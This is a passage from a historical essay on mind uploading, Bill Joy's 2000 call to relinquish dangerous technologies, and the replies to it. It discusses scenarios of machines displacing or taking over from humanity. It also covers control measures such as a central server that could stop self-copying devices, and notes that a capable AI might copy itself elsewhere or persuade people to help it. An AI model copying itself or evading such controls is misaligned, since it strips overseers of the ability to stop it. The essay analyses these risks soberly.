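Even Moravec wanted to keep transformed humans at a distance. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he thought that a human who became an extensible robot could grow into "something seriously dangerous". He would have let people convert only if they gave up their legal standing as humans, including the vote and a guaranteed income, and left Earth with enough money to set up a home in space. He called such people "Exes", and one of the bodies he imagined for them was a giant robotic bush with branches upon branches (Blair, *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*).

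### Whether AI would arrive first

A team of uploads can help only if it exists before dangerous AI does. Hanson assumed in his scenario that AI is very hard, and Sandberg and Bostrom recognised that AI might overtake emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far away AI was. A well-defined goal makes emulation easier to plan, but it is no reason to expect emulation before AI.

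Estimates of the computing power needed suggest that AI would arrive before uploading. Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs that do roughly the same job, which need about a billion instructions per second. He multiplied that by 10,000 for the whole brain and got 10 trillion. This estimate is for software that does the brain's work in whatever way suits a computer. The least demanding emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom thought likely to work needs 100,000 times as much computing power, because it has to imitate the neurons as well. If both figures are even roughly right, computers good enough for AI become affordable two or three decades before computers good enough for an upload.

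Supporters of uploading could try to make it arrive before AI by funding brain research. Salamon was less certain of this than of anything else in her talk. Uploading needs better computers, better brain imaging and better computational neuroscience, the study of how neurons process information. She thought the neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and that more funding could speed it up. But progress in any of the three would also help people who wanted to build AI on the brain's principles.

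AI designers have an advantage over uploaders because they can use partial results. A good theory of how the brain learns might be enough for an AI designer, while uploaders would still have to scan a whole brain and get every important detail right. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves listed applications to AI among the benefits of partial success. The objection is strong, and it resembles Yudkowsky's point about the bird and the 747. Brain research reduces the danger only if it speeds up uploading more than it speeds up AI, and nobody had shown that it would.

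Even if uploads came first, they would not stay ahead for long by default. Salamon pointed out that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can do so faster. The uploads would have to finish the safety work, or agree to stop AI research, before one of them built a successor.

### Uploads among machine minds

If they failed to do either, they would have to compete with artificial minds. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, expected humans to do badly. He imagined a market in which programs and uploaded humans trade the products of their work for memory and computing time. The programs would deal with data directly. An uploaded human would need a simulated body to stay sane, and would have to see other programs as animals or demons and accounting entries as gold coins. All this would use computing time. Moravec compared the human to someone in a deep diving suit "plodding along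 among a troupe of acrobatic dolphins".

To compete better, uploads might first drop the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, keeping only the details they would notice. They would still be slower than the AIs, so they might buy programs from them to replace their inner mental processes one at a time. Moravec thought the resulting mind might be wonderfully clear, but that nobody could still consider it human. This did not trouble him much; he had already written in *Mind Children* that a mind hoping for immortality "must be prepared to adapt constantly from the inside".

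Moravec's argument was a severe problem for anyone who saw uploading as a way to save human values, but it assumes open competition. He allowed that a few humans might survive by making art with a human flavour. A government could perhaps also reserve resources for minds that could not earn them, but it would have to be stronger than the AIs.

### What copying would select

Human values might not survive even in a world with no AI, because uploads would compete with one another. In Hanson's example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She agrees if she thinks the copy will earn enough to have a life worth living, and she accepts further offers on the same terms until wages fall to the lowest level she finds tolerable. Other lawyers lose their jobs, and copies of her come to make up a large share of all contract lawyers. The same would happen in other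 trades, and investors would speed it up by lending to capable people willing to live on very little.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that one in every 100 uploads accepts copying and doubles its numbers every month, while the other 99 never copy themselves. After seven months there would be 128 copiers for every 99 non-copiers, a majority of about 56%. After a year, copiers would make up nearly 98% of uploads. The typical opinion about copying would have reversed without anyone changing their mind.

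Hanson thought that uploaded people would need money for computers to run their copies, so those who copied themselves recklessly would gain in numbers for a while and then lose out. Selection would favour those who made copies when it was profitable. They would give up pleasures that did not make them more productive, and they might think of a copy's death as little worse than forgetting a drunken evening.

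Hanson was fairly relaxed about what uploads would mean for ordinary people. He expected total wealth to grow, so people who owned shares could stop working and still get richer, and a tax on uploads could compensate those who lost their wages. He opposed delay because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, which would make the change more sudden and give the first people to upload a bigger advantage over everyone else. He also thought that uploads who lived and traded among ordinary people would have little reason to attack them.

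Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, was much more worried. He described futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every form of being that we care about. Happiness, humour and even conscious experience might disappear if minds without them did the work more efficiently. Hanson would presumably reply that the poor but numerous copies would value their own lives. That is a good reply only if the copies still have something like human experience, which competition might remove.

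Shulman argued that competition would favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members willingly die for the group. Such a group could save a copy of a worker at peak productivity, run a new copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. This might multiply output several times, and workers who wanted to live could not match it. A country that forbade the practice would soon fall behind one that allowed it, because economies of emulations might double every few weeks. Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. A retaliatory strike that killed 90% of the attackers would appal ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its dead as soon as it had new hardware.

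Bostrom argued that, in some circumstances, people could prevent such outcomes only by coordinating worldwide to change which traits evolution rewards. Shulman thought that superorganisms would make such coordination easier, and that people should choose and test the first emulations very carefully so that benevolent ones would do the coordinating. But an authority strong enough to control the evolution of every mind on Earth could also become the permanent tyranny he feared. People who uploaded to escape domination by machines would have to risk either that tyranny or competition changing them beyond recognition.

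### Brain maps in the 2020s

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that computers were already powerful enough to simulate a fruit fly's brain. Scientists did not publish the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain until 2024, so something other than computing power evidently held the work back. A fly's brain has about 139,000 neurons, and a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. Also in 2024, researchers used the diagram to build a simple model of the whole fly brain, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. The model was still far from a copy of a particular fly with that fly's memories.

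Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammal brains. In 2025 an American project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 500 million synapses. A human brain is more than a million times that volume. Late that year a Japanese supercomputer ran a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, but its developers had built it from general data about mouse brains rather than a scan of one mouse.

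Computers have also improved more slowly than the faster of the two trends in the 2008 estimates. On that trend, $1 million would have bought 10^18 operations per second in 2019, but the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard test did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, is preparing a revised roadmap.

AI has advanced far faster than brain emulation. By 2026 AI systems were writing software, proving new theorems and working for hours without help, and none of them had come from a scanned brain. Salamon had briefly considered that people might reach emulation with help from a partly controlled AI. That now looks more likely than the order she hoped for, in which emulation came first. AI software already traced most of the neurons in the fly and mouse brain maps, and people corrected its mistakes.

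## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies, 2000

Supporters of merger and uploading mostly assumed that the research would continue. Bill Joy heard their predictions, found them believable, and concluded that people should stop some of the research. His essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, which the technology magazine *Wired* published in April 2000, became the best-known case for relinquishment.

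Joy had spent his career building computers and software. He recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bill Joy* (2011) that he grew up in the suburbs of Detroit, the son of two schoolteachers. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he led the design of a widely used version of the Unix operating system. He co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems in 1982, became its chief scientist and helped develop the Java programming language. In 1997 President Clinton appointed him co-chairman of a committee that advised the government on information technology.

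### A conversation in a hotel bar

In the autumn of 1998, Joy was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle after a conference when Ray Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument from a panel that Joy had missed. Kurzweil said that humans would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle said this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, and he was alarmed to hear an inventor he respected argue that they could exist soon. Searle's objection offered little reassurance, because a machine could replace people without being conscious.

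Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most was a long quotation from Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose name appears only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

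Kaczynski asks readers to suppose that machines can do everything better than people, so that no human work is necessary. People would then either let the machines make all the decisions or keep control of the machines.

If machines make the decisions, nobody can predict the results, and the human race is at their mercy. People could gradually reach this point without choosing to, by handing over each decision that machines make better. Kaczynski thought society might become so complex that people could no longer understand the decisions that keep it running, and that switching the machines off would then amount to suicide.

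Kaczynski expected that if people kept control, a tiny elite would run the large systems and no longer need everyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity, and a more humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest died out. A kind-hearted elite would look after people's health, find them hobbies and treat anyone who was dissatisfied. He thought such people might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

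Kaczynski's account of dependence is persuasive because a sensible person might take each step. His argument about the elite is weaker because he assumes that a small group must control any large system, as he believed one already did, and doesn't consider whether voters or courts could restrain it. Joy reprints the whole passage without distinguishing the two arguments.

Joy found support for Kaczynski in *Robot*, where Moravec compared people with the marsupials of South America. Moravec wrote that when the isthmus of Panama joined the continents, placental mammals from the north displaced almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years, although the northern animals had only slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems. He argued that robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market, because robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space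 and drive their prices so high that people could not afford to live.

Moravec's biological example is doubtful, because the replacement of South America's marsupials took much longer than he thought and was less one-sided. Opossums still live there and have spread north. His economic argument does not depend on the example, but it does assume a completely free market. Moravec noted that governments could instead tax the robot industries and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. Joy still called the scenario a "textbook dystopia", because Moravec expected the robots to succeed us in the end.

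Joy flew to Los Angeles to discuss these passages over dinner with his friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy was not reassured, and he had reason not to be, because Kaczynski thought people would lose control by getting used to gradual change.

### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Joy feared three fields, which he grouped under the initials GNR: genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included machine intelligence.

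Joy had warned about the ethics of nanotechnology at a conference in 1989, but physicists later persuaded him that it might never work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy had expected progress in computer chips to slow around 2010. He now expected it to continue for 30 years, so that by 2030 manufacturers could mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 (about 20 doublings, at one every 18 months).

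His argument has four main premises. The products of GNR can copy themselves, so a small release could become a very large one. Individuals or small groups would need only knowledge to use these technologies, whereas a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large plants. Companies are developing them for profit, through many small steps that each look sensible. Computers will soon be powerful enough to make all this possible. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

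These premises do not apply equally to the three fields:

| Premise | Engineered diseases | Nanotechnology | Intelligent machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can copy itself | Yes, as natural viruses already do | Yes, if someone builds a self-copying device | Only once robots can build robots |
| Small groups need only knowledge | Yes, in time | Yes, in time | Joy hardly argues for this |
| Profit drives the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
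| It needs far more powerful computers | For design | For design | For the intelligence itself |

Joy's chief worry about genetics was a "white plague". The phrase comes from a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, makes a disease that kills selectively. Joy thought someone might release such a disease by accident, as an act of war or as terrorism.

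In nanotechnology, Joy feared the assembler, a machine that would build things molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), had warned that tough artificial bacteria might spread like pollen and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. People in the field called this the "gray goo problem". Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but more than 26 years later nobody has built one.

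Joy wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because software was so fragile. But computers with the power of a human brain seemed about 30 years away, and he thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. He believed it would then be a small step to a robot species that made improved copies of itself. He had also learned in his career that engineers tend to overestimate their design abilities, so he doubted that such a future would go as well as its enthusiasts imagined.

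Joy expects greater computing power to produce intelligence but doesn't explain how. The Register's news report *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* praised his essay but pointed to the relative failure of artificial intelligence up to then and doubted that a robotic world was possible within our lifetimes. Joy's guess now looks much better than that objection, since more computing power was a large part of what made AI succeed. His premise about small groups has held up less well for AI. Companies train the leading systems of 2026 on specialised chips in enormous data centres, so building one takes large facilities, as processing uranium does, and not just an expert's knowledge. However, anyone who obtains a trained system's files can copy it.

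Joy therefore made two arguments. The first was that a few people, through malice or carelessness, could release something that spreads and kills. The second, which he took from Kaczynski and Moravec, was that machines could displace humanity by being useful and profitable, without an accident or anyone intending harm. Laboratory inspections might reveal that someone is making a plague, but not that an economy is gradually becoming dependent on machines.

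In 2000, Joy gave two interviewers different answers about whom to fear. In April he told Salon, in *Killjoy*, that he was not worried about commercial companies and wanted above all to keep the power of these technologies from "crazy people". He told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about an ordinary business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw. Both fears are reasonable, but keeping dangerous tools inside responsible companies would help only against the "crazy people".

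### Why he ruled out the alternatives

Joy settled on relinquishment by ruling out other responses. To show how serious the danger was, he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving.

Some people proposed leaving Earth using probes that would copy themselves as they travelled between stars. Joy thought that if Kurzweil and Moravec were right, humans might have to leave by the middle of the 21st century. He asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, who would be most of humanity. He also expected the colonists to take their problems with them.

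Others proposed defences, such as Drexler's nanotechnological shield, which would act as an immune system for the whole biosphere. Joy answered that the shield could develop an autoimmune disease and attack the life it was meant to protect. He thought shields against engineered diseases and robots would face similar difficulties, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. In the interview with Walker, he added that a defender has to stop every virus, including unknown ones, because an attacker needs only one to get through.

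This is a strong objection to relying on defence alone, but Joy overstated it. A defence that stops most attacks is still worth having, and a better hospital ventilator or a faster test for infection creates no danger comparable to a plague. His example of the autoimmune shield works because Drexler's shield, unlike many defences, would itself have been a powerful, active technology.

Joy rejected merger because he doubted that the result would still be human. He also questioned the wish for near immortality that made merger attractive. Following the French writer Jacques Attali, he suggested fraternity as a better utopia, one in which each person's happiness depends on the happiness of others.

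Joy concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic alternative he could see, but he reached this conclusion by eliminating other options from an incomplete list. He hardly considered designing intelligent machines to be safe. He mentioned Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics in a footnote, and cited Moravec's suggestion that people pass laws requiring robot industries to be "nice", but he didn't examine whether such measures could work. In another footnote, he dismissed ordinary regulation, calling the prospect of relying only on government regulation for protection "not a comforting thought", although his own plan would need a great deal of it.

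### What Joy proposed

Joy used "relinquishment" to mean limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This goes further than banning a weapon, because some research would never be done. Joy valued open inquiry, as scientists do, and knew that relinquishment conflicted with it. But he argued that people have to reconsider that value if unlimited inquiry puts everyone in danger of extinction.

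Joy had covered the same dangers in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, but there he asked only for a discussion of what humans want to become. The Academy printed the talk after the essay, as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000).

Joy never lists in the essay what people should give up. He writes of "certain" GNR technologies, which suggests something less than whole fields. He also says that people might understand what to relinquish if they could first agree on what they wanted as a species, but such agreement would take a very long time. In *Manifest Technology*, a largely sympathetic profile, the journalist Dixon (2000) noted that Joy offered little practical help beyond the proposal itself.

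Joy's model was President Nixon's decision in 1969 to give up American biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy explained that these weapons take enormous effort to create, but that others, including rogue states and terrorists, can then copy them easily. A country that develops them therefore creates a future threat to itself. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 turned such decisions into international law, although the Soviet Union secretly broke the first.

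The reasoning applies well to a disease that only a government could create but anyone could copy, and less well to intelligent machines. A government could give up anthrax bombs with little harm to its economy, but a country that gave up machine intelligence would lose something that companies, hospitals and armies wanted.

Joy hoped that each success would make the next one easier, until people had a habit of giving up dangerous technologies. He wanted to start with nuclear weapons. If the world kept only 100 of them, he wrote, their total destructive power would be roughly that of the Second World War, and they would no longer threaten extinction. He admitted that this would be hard, since the US Senate had recently rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests.

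For GNR he proposed the following measures:

- Inspectors would check that people had really stopped the forbidden work. They would need access to physical laboratories and also to activity online, because much of the work would take place on computers.
- Companies would have to be much more open, and in return would get new forms of protection for their intellectual property.
- Scientists and engineers would adopt a strong code of conduct, similar to the Hippocratic oath that doctors swear.
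- They would report colleagues or employers who broke the rules, even at a high personal cost.

The oath partly answered a call from Hans Bethe, one of the most senior surviving physicists of the Manhattan Project. Fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe had asked all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

In the Salon interview, Joy also discussed trade secrets, saying that a secret patent could let a company studying a dangerous virus to find a cure own its results without publishing them. He was not sure this would work, because he could not see how anyone would enforce a patent that others were not allowed to read. He compared the idea to a trial in which the accused does not know the charge, and said it might even make things worse.

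### The difficulties he admitted

Joy wrote that verifying relinquishment would be difficult but not impossible. He argued that it is hardest where forbidden work looks most like legitimate work, and that the two look very much alike in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. For example, a laboratory that studies how a virus spreads may be developing a vaccine or a weapon. He wanted inspections similar to those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

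The comparison with biological weapons gave Joy's case limited support because the 1972 convention had no inspectors. Governments were negotiating an inspection system when Joy wrote, but the talks collapsed in 2001. The chemical weapons treaty did have inspectors, but they looked for particular chemicals and the factories that make them.

Joy told Salon that at least seven things made these technologies harder to regulate than nuclear ones. Progress is very fast. Self-replication lets one person do widespread harm, and nobody can recall what that person releases. The work is commercial, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can take part. The products blur the line between machines and living things, which makes them harder to understand. Nobody can foresee what the research will lead to, and Joy cited the cloned sheep Dolly as a complete surprise.

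Joy's proposal has a serious problem if discoveries are surprises. He believed that an idea can't be taken back once it is out, because people can copy it freely, so relinquishment has to come before the discovery. But if discoveries are surprises, nobody knows beforehand which line of research to stop. A ban may come too late if it waits for clear evidence of danger, but banning research early enough will mean stopping a lot of work that would have been harmless or useful.

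Inspections are at least conceivable if only a few hundred laboratories can do the dangerous work, but Joy's worst case was a world in which everyone with a personal computer could do it. He told Salon that something would then have to be restricted, whether people's actions, the information or the tools. His plan therefore makes much more sense as a way to prevent that world than as a response to it.

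Joy doubted that he would succeed. He told *The New York Times* that he did not think anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world (Markoff, 2000). He told Salon that any action was a very long way off, because scientists, businesses and governments were all happy with things as they were.

### The atomic bomb as a warning

Joy saw biological weapons as a hopeful precedent for giving up a technology, and the atomic bomb as a warning. The physicists began their work fearing that Hitler would get the bomb first. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some thought they should perhaps stop. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, argued for continuing so that the new United Nations would know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy found this reason strange and thought it more likely that the work continued because the project had built up momentum, with the first test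 so close.

The physicists also went ahead despite a small risk that the test would set fire to the atmosphere and destroy the world. A revised calculation had put the chance at three in a million, though Edward Teller, who raised the problem, said he was later able to rule it out. Joy thought researchers in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were in a similar position, excited by what they could do and driven by competition and money.

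After the war Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed that countries hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Joy described this as a form of relinquishment. The report led to the Baruch Plan, named after the financier Bernard Baruch, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946 but which the United Nations never adopted. Joy took his explanation from the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought Baruch had doomed the plan by insisting on conventional sanctions, but that Stalin's government would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

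Joy concluded that the world had very quickly lost its chance to avoid the arms race. He regretted that the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, began only in 1957, about 15 years too late. But if Rhodes was right about Stalin, that chance may never have existed, and the episode shows the need for a rival willing to agree more than the need to act early.

Joy answered that the Cold War was over and the United States faced no implacable enemy, so people were racing out of habit, desire, economic pressure and a competitive need to know. He feared that an arms race over GNR might still begin and would then be very hard to end. His argument was a fair reason to act in 2000, but it is a weaker reason for confidence in 2026, when the United States and China are open rivals in AI.

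### How people received the essay

Joy wanted a wider public discussion and quickly got one. *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a short item in the Colorado press, lists his appearances between 13 and 17 March 2000, including those on CNN, National Public Radio, *Good Morning America* and Canadian television. By October he was giving talks or publishing follow-up articles at least once a week, according to Dixon. Some people compared his essay to Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. The comparison is odd because Einstein's letter helped to start the kind of work that Joy wanted scientists to refuse.

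Joy's warning drew much of its attention because of who he was. Social critics had issued such warnings before, but Markoff thought it striking to hear one from a leading computer researcher. Markoff also quoted Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, then on leave, who said that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, because change frightens them. That fear may explain why people make such predictions, but it does not show that Joy's was wrong.

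About 1,000 people came to Stanford University to watch Joy debate Moravec and other optimists. Salon reported that the audience liked his call for limits but his fellow scientists were unconvinced. He also sent the essay to a few hundred senior colleagues at Sun and received about 25 replies, all supportive. He acknowledged that people who disliked it might have been afraid to say so, though he thought this unlikely at Sun.

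*Wired* printed responses from 85 readers in its July issue. A contributor to a mailing list of Extropians, who were enthusiasts for radical technology, had expected the readers to attack Joy as the list's members had. In *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), the contributor reported with disappointment that most responses were generally favourable, and predicted that every interest group would soon demand that somebody relinquish something.

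Libertarians were divided. The subtitle of Virginia Postrel's *Joy, to the World*, in Reason, called the essay "a techno-celebrity's childish manifesto". In *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, Trei (2000) urged readers of Politech, a mailing list about politics and technology, to take the essay seriously because Joy was "not a nut" and had a reputation to lose.

### What Joy has said since

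Joy kept to his main position for several years, but he talked more and more about disease and less about robots. The British magazine *Resurgence* published his article "Forfeiting the Future" in autumn 2001 (Resurgence, *Author Profile*). According to Ito's *Brainstorm 2004 notes* (2004), Joy told a conference in July 2004 that a crisis would draw attention away from terrorism and war. One of his examples was a global pandemic, which he hoped would leave people with more respect for natural systems and more interest in health.

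He also became more specific about policy. According to Heron's *Bill Joy in NYT require insurance for risky research*, he proposed in *The New York Times Magazine* that businesses should have to insure themselves against catastrophe if their peers considered their research risky. Guilds of scientists would have the authority to restrict access to dangerous ideas, such as the genetic code of the plague. Compulsory insurance would be easier to introduce than a ban, and it would give companies a financial reason to avoid the most dangerous work. But no insurer could pay for the end of civilisation, just as Joy had noted in 2000 that no developer could bear the cost of destroying the biosphere.

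In his TED talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy (2006) said that society had to limit individuals' access to "pandemic power". He still thought attackers had the advantage, but he now also wanted "sensible defense", because no limit would stop every crazy person. This was a change from the essay, where he had treated defensive shields as unachievable, undesirable or both. Earlier in 2006, his venture-capital firm had announced a $200 million initiative to fund companies working on defences against pandemics and biological attack. Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, presented this as Joy putting his message into action.

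He still did not think defences would be enough. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* reproduces a passage of the talk in which he said that more technology could not solve the problem of managing technology. He also said he had signed a contract to write a book on these dangers, but he never published it.

Joy later invested in clean energy, and he seems to have taken little part in the public argument over AI in the 2020s. The announcement for a talk he gave at Berkeley, CSGE's *50 Years of Advancements*, still lists the *Wired* essay among his achievements and describes him as an investor in and unpaid adviser to the AI company Nodra.AI. The talk was mostly a history of computing since 1975, with some thoughts on managing technology, climate change and the future of AI computing.

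## The replies to Joy, from 2000

Several people who replied to Joy shared his fears and rejected only his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against commentators who thought the dangerous technologies would never work. But he thought Joy was wrong to want to stop research in broad fields.

### How much to give up

Kurzweil accepted that people should relinquish some things, and he saw the dispute as one about how broadly to do it. Kaczynski wanted people to renounce all modern technology, while Kurzweil read Joy as wanting them to renounce whole fields such as nanotechnology. This reading may be a little unfair, since Joy never listed what he wanted people to give up. Kurzweil himself proposed what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would ban particular dangerous applications and let the rest of the field continue.

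He doubted that anyone could stop a whole field. Engineers have been making things smaller for decades, and nanotechnology consists of many separate projects, with different aims, that are taking this trend down to the scale of atoms. A government could not cancel them all as it could a single programme. He also thought that any company or country that dropped out would be committing economic suicide.

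Kurzweil then quoted Kaczynski, naming him only after the quotation, as he had in the book that alarmed Joy. Kaczynski argued that technology is one system and that people cannot discard its bad parts and keep the good ones. Modern medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and an economy rich enough to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil said Kaczynski was right on this point.

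The argument is also a problem for Kurzweil, because if nobody can separate the good parts of technology from the bad, nobody can ban only the bad applications. His best answer would be that products are easier to separate than knowledge. A useful nanomachine and a destructive one may rely on the same chemistry, but an engineer must still choose to build a machine that can replicate in the wild.

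### Two safeguards for nanotechnology and a test case

Kurzweil's main example was an ethical guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded with Christine Peterson. Under the guideline, nanotechnologists would agree not to develop physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

Nanotechnologists could make this promise without giving up much, because the machines the guideline ruled out were difficult to design and few companies had any reason to want them. A factory's machines have to work only in the factory, where engineers can supply power and pure materials. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, quoted the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, who said that artificial replicators work in carefully controlled surroundings and that one as adaptable as a living thing would be far harder to design.

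Merkle had also proposed a safeguard called the broadcast architecture. A living cell carries its own instructions in its DNA, so it can divide wherever it finds food. Merkle's devices would instead have to get their instructions from a secure central server each time they made a copy, so the operators could stop the copying by switching the server off. Kurzweil thought this could make nanotechnology safer than biology in one respect, and he speculated that engineers might one day replace the DNA in living cells with a similar system. Drexler's simpler idea was to build machines that soon stop working without some essential ingredient that is rare in nature.

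All these measures protect well against accidents, but they do little against someone who wants to cause a disaster, because that person can build a device with the instructions inside. Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, acknowledged that each level of protection works only against threats up to a certain sophistication. He therefore also wanted regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance.

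Kurzweil's evidence that such a mixture could work was the response to computer viruses, self-copying programs that had not existed a few decades earlier. Some people had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but Kurzweil estimated that defenders had kept the damage to much less than 0.1% of the benefit people got from computers. He thought the fact that computer viruses rarely kill anyone made his case stronger. It makes more people willing to release them and leaves defenders fairly relaxed, so he expected a far more intense response to anything lethal.

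Kurzweil was probably right about the effort, but the defenders didn't succeed through effort alone. They learned from thousands of infections that left the victims alive, and they could send a repair around the world in hours. Covid-19 was a fairer test. The response was as intense as Kurzweil could have hoped, with vaccines designed within weeks and the first ones approved within a year, but well over a million people had died by then.

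Kurzweil also argued in 2004 that defenders had controlled computer viruses because knowledge about them was widely available, and that restricting it would have slowed the response. A year later he made an exception and sided with Joy, who had wanted limits on certain kinds of knowledge. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, noted that the two had jointly condemned the online publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus and called for international agreements to limit such publications.

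### Whether AI has an equivalent

The way companies now offer their most capable AI models resembles the broadcast architecture. Users send requests over the internet, but the trained system stays on the company's computers, where the company can change it or switch it off. A model that anyone can download is more like a living cell, because every copy is complete. However, Merkle's server would control devices with no plans of their own, whereas a capable AI might copy itself to other computers or persuade somebody to do it.

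An AI version of the Foresight guideline might forbid systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. AI companies would give up much more by following it than nanotechnologists would have by following the original, because customers badly want AI that can write software, and that skill also helps build better AI.

In his 2004 statement, Kurzweil called unfriendly AI the most daunting challenge. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that no "purely technical strategy" would work against it, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around the measures of a lesser one. In a magazine article that the Foresight Institute excerpted, he put his hope in open, gradual progress in which each step has to win acceptance in the market. He thought this was the most likely way for technology to reflect widely shared human values.

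In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Bill Hibbard answered that Kurzweil could hardly have preferred an open market for nuclear weapons, and that AI needed the same safeguards as other dangerous technologies. A market is a poor safeguard because customers reject only products that serve them badly, so they would still buy a machine that behaved well until it was powerful. Yudkowsky, who also opposed relinquishment, thought the protection had to come from the machine's design.

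### Who would obey a ban

Kurzweil argued that if governments banned a broad field, the work would continue underground, where less responsible people such as terrorists would have all the expertise. The philosopher Max More had made a similar argument in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought it obvious that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the power with those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". More wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, so that they would have defences first.

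The law professor Glenn Harlan Reynolds set out the practical difficulties in his 2003 article *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*. He began with Drexler, who at first kept quiet about nanotechnology because he feared where it might lead, but realised that if he could think of it, so could others. Drexler later found that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated the basic principles decades earlier.

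Reynolds expected a ban to fail for four reasons:

- **Definition.** A narrow ban on assemblers would allow nearly all the research that leads to them, while a broad one would also catch chip-making and much of biotechnology.
- **Concealment.** Researchers mostly needed computers and microscopes, which they often built themselves, so inspectors would have nothing distinctive to look for.
- **Bureaucracy.** Scientists would need approval for any work near the forbidden area, which would slow legitimate research without stopping secret projects.
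- **Perfection.** A ban that stopped 99.999% of the research would still let a few underground projects through.

The last point is convincing for a device that one hidden team could build and that would then spread by itself. It is less convincing where the danger grows with the size of the effort, or where a delay would give people time to prepare. An imperfect ban that delayed a dangerous technology by ten years could still be well worth having.

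Kurzweil's warning about terrorists also assumes they could do the work alone. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists but still failed to make an effective biological weapon. A group that can't draw on a legal industry's suppliers and published research may make little progress.

### Coercion

More outlined his argument about authoritarian control but left the full version for another essay. He wrote that people who limited the pursuit of knowledge in the past had burned books, forbidden dangerous reading and put science under state control. He considered voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and thought that enforced relinquishment would be a "frightening dystopia". Kurzweil agreed that stopping work on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require a totalitarian system.

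Brown and Duguid also used a historical example to warn about exaggerated threats. The economist Thomas Malthus calculated that by 2000 the population would grow 256-fold and food production only ninefold. The population grew about sixfold and food production kept up, but his argument had already helped to justify the harsh treatment of the poor in nineteenth-century Britain.

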